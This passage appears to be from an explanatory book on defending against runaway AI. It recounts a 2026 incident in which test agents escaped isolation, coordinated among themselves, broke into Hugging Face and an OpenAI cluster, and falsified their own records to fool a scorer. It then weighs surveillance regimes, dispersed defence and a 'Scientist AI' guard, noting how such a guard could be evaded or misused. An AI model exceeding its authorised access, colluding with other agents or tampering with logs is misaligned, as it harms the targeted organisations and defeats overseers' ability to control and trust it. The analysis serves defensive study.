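Asking permission also takes a deferential system time. In the earlier off-switch example, the gain from asking someone who never errs was 10(1 − p), where p is now the probability that the action is good. If waiting loses 3 points because an attack is spreading, the machine should act without asking once p passes 0.7. An assistance game handles the delay sensibly, but the resulting defender might disconnect a hospital's network when it is only about 70 per cent sure that it should.

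People could approve some responses in advance, such as cancelling a stolen password, and require the machine to ask about the rest. This would let the machine respond quickly in emergencies that people had foreseen, but an attacker would have a reason to create other kinds.

### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of people trying to stop a capable AI system after it had escaped. The agents weren't strictly fixed-goal systems, but many of them behaved much like the coffee robot. They were taking a test of their hacking ability, often with tasks that seemed impossible, and they kept trying to pass it after recognising that they had gone beyond what anyone had authorised.

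Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, of the AI risk research organizations METR and Redwood Research, give the clearest account of the scale in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

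The dates come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its longer technical report:

- In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and getting internet access that it wasn't supposed to have.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the hacking test and advised that they didn't need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after an outage, staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. They took it offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July.
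- Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible.
- On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. It saw no connection with Hugging Face at first.
- On 20 July, OpenAI made the connection and told Hugging Face. It announced its involvement the next day.

No one identified the source until nine days after the break-in began, four days after the public announcement. OpenAI had missed several earlier chances. The formula for catching an attacker assumes that someone shuts the attacker down, but in May and June people at OpenAI noticed the agents and let them continue.

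There may have been an even earlier chance. In September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found signs that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and begun probing the site on 13 May, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026). The researchers who reviewed the evidence didn't find that the probing led to a breach. OpenAI said it had already disclosed the 13 May event.

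Hugging Face noticed the break-in first, with the help of AI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that language models sorted through its security data and helped pick out signs of an attack. Other AI agents then analysed a log of more than 17,000 actions in hours instead of days. This gives some support to the idea of using AI against AI, although Hugging Face's tools detected and analysed the attack and did not fight the attackers.

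Speed mattered too. Hugging Face later recovered traces of about 17,600 actions over some four and a half days, or roughly one every 22 seconds. While a defender waited five minutes for a person's approval, the agents would have taken about 14 more actions. Most of the actions failed, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, but thousands of failures did not stop the agents.

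### Why this was an easier case

Hugging Face removed the attackers from its systems, repaired the flaws they had used and replaced the stolen credentials. But it couldn't switch off the agents, because they were running on someone else's computers. After 13 July, the agents turned to OpenAI's network, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

OpenAI could stop the agents because it owned the computers and wanted to stop them. It halted the test, cut the agents' network access and locked away the model mainly responsible. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down everything using that family of models, then found one more version and shut that down on 29 July. Even with full control of its own systems, OpenAI took nine days from identifying the source to find every running version.

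Identifying the attacker also required the two companies to cooperate. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored and contacted the company. During its own investigation, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and found the same storage account. Without that conversation, Hugging Face would have had a detailed record of the attack but would not have known who was behind it.

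A malicious developer wouldn't have made the call. It would have kept the logs to itself, denied involvement and perhaps moved the model to other computers. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier thinks that if the model had come from a Chinese company, the result would have been an international crisis. In that case, blaming the wrong party could have been as dangerous as taking too long to identify the right one.

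The agents also didn't try very hard to hide from people. At least a fifth of those that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their own records, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained successful falsifications. These were small, and in the cases examined, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer. An attacker that wanted to mislead human investigators could have made the evidence far less reliable.

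Even with access to transcripts, the investigators found it hard to determine why the agents acted as they did. Hugging Face thought the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. The outside investigators spent only six days in total at OpenAI and didn't examine how the company had detected or handled the incident, so the account of who noticed what at OpenAI comes largely from the company itself.

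In some ways, this case makes defence look harder than it would usually be. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that it uses in its products. The agents started inside OpenAI's network and had far more computing power than most criminals could afford. A small group with a stolen model would have fewer resources, and Hugging Face is presumably better prepared now. But these defensive advantages may not last, because OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach similar capabilities soon.

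### One system in charge

If defenders can't reliably stop an attacker that is already loose, they might try to prevent any rival from becoming strong enough to attack. A single dominant AI, or a government with one, could watch everyone able to build a dangerous system and step in before they finished.

Bostrom gave the general argument for such monitoring in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. His main example is a world where anyone could make a nuclear weapon from easily available materials. A few people among billions would use one, and ordinary policing would come too late because it mostly punishes people afterwards.

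Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably prevent small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes, the world can't reliably solve problems that need global cooperation, and people have a wide range of motives. If a capable fixed-goal system became cheap enough for thousands of people to build, it would fit his description of a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

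To show what sufficient policing might involve, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones. Software would screen the recordings and alert human officers to anything suspicious. He doesn't recommend building this now, and he accepts that such powers could strengthen a despotic government, but he argues that a world with a black ball might have no safer option.

False alarms would be one practical problem. Suppose 1,000 people among 8 billion are trying to build a dangerous AI, and the monitor catches all of them but wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000. It would flag about 8 million innocent people, or 8,000 for every real builder. Watching only people with access to powerful chips would greatly reduce false alarms, but only while dangerous systems still need those chips.

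Tyranny is the worse danger. The AI at the centre of the regime would defer to whoever controlled it, and that ruler might never lose power. If the AI's model of people were wrong, as in Carey's example, nobody outside would be strong enough to correct it. A dominant defender would remove the problem of many independent developers, but everything would then depend on a single developer.

The case for it is therefore stronger the more likely a catastrophe is without it. Nobody knows whether a catastrophe is otherwise nearly certain or whether other measures can keep the risk low. The people in charge of a temporary regime would decide when it ended, so it might not be a compromise in practice.

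### Many defenders

The alternative is to leave power dispersed and make the world harder to attack. Companies, governments and volunteers would use AI to find weaknesses in software, watch for new diseases and protect important infrastructure. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued for this approach in 2023. He wants developers to speed up technologies that favour defence over attack.

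Repairing software doesn't require anyone to know who the attacker is or persuade every developer to cooperate. A repaired program resists criminals, foreign governments and runaway agents. Anthropic fixed thousands of security problems while it delayed training, which gives some idea of how much repair work there is to do.

Hugging Face also benefited from having more than one supplier of AI. When its staff asked commercial models to analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked many of the requests because they couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. Forlini reports that these models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. Attackers can retrain openly released models, but in this case an open model also let the defenders do analysis that the closed models had blocked.

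A dispersed defence can recover from one member's mistake, whereas a dominant defender might not recover from its own. But a dispersed defence is only as fast as its slowest members, and many hospitals and water companies run old software and have few security staff. In the calculation with 1,000 targets, hardening 900 of them still leaves the attacker with 100. Better detection in one place helps the others only if organisations share what they find, and companies have reasons to keep quiet about a breach.

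Each additional defender brings another capable AI system. If each of these systems has even a small chance of turning into a fixed-goal one, adding defenders also adds some of the risk they are meant to reduce.

### A guard with no goals

Bengio has proposed a way to avoid relying on powerful agents for defence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper he co-wrote, describes a "Scientist AI" designed to understand the world without acting in it. One of its two main parts generates theories to explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It isn't trained to pursue goals in the world, so in principle it would have no goal that gave it a reason to protect itself.

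As a guard, a Scientist AI would receive each action that another system proposed and estimate the probability that it would cause serious harm. If the estimate was above a set limit, a simple program would block the action. The guard would consider several theories, because the data might fit more than one. Suppose an agent asks to run an unfamiliar program, and the guard's estimates look like this:

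| Theory | Probability that the theory is true | Chance of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| The program is routine | 90% | 0.1% |
| The program has a security flaw | 9% | 5% |
| The program is an attack | 1% | 90% |

The overall chance of harm is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.9, or about 1.4 per cent. A limit of 1 per cent would block the program, and a limit of 2 per cent would allow it. Most of the estimated risk comes from the least likely theory, so a guard that left out that theory would put the risk at about 0.5 per cent and approve the program under either limit. In a 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggested a more cautious rule, which judges an action by the worst theory that is still reasonably plausible. Under this rule, the estimated risk would be 5 per cent if the guard excluded theories with a probability below 5 per cent, and 90 per cent if it included all three.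 A more cautious guard would catch more attacks but also block more ordinary work.

The July attack offers indirect evidence for guards of this sort. Afterwards, OpenAI ran the automatic reviewer from its products on some of the agents' records and found that it would have flagged many dangerous actions. But the reviewer isn't a Scientist AI, it hadn't been running during the hacking test, and OpenAI already knew about the attack when it tested the reviewer. The blocked requests at Hugging Face also show that a guard's false alarms can cause problems during an emergency.

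A guard needs much less power than a dominant AI because it only has to reject actions. But people could misuse a Scientist AI serving as a guard by asking it which action was most likely to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer, and asking again. A short program that repeated these steps would turn it into the planner for a fixed-goal system. Its owners would have to protect it from theft as carefully as they would a powerful agent.

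A guard also has to be placed between a system and the outside world. A careful developer can put one around its own agents, but a developer who wants a fixed-goal system will leave it out. Other people could still place guards at services that such a system would need to use, such as banks, cloud providers, DNA synthesis companies and sites like Hugging Face, and check incoming requests without the developer's consent. Each guard could check only the request it received, so an attacker could divide a harmful plan into steps that looked harmless. The attacker could also send the steps to companies that had no guard.
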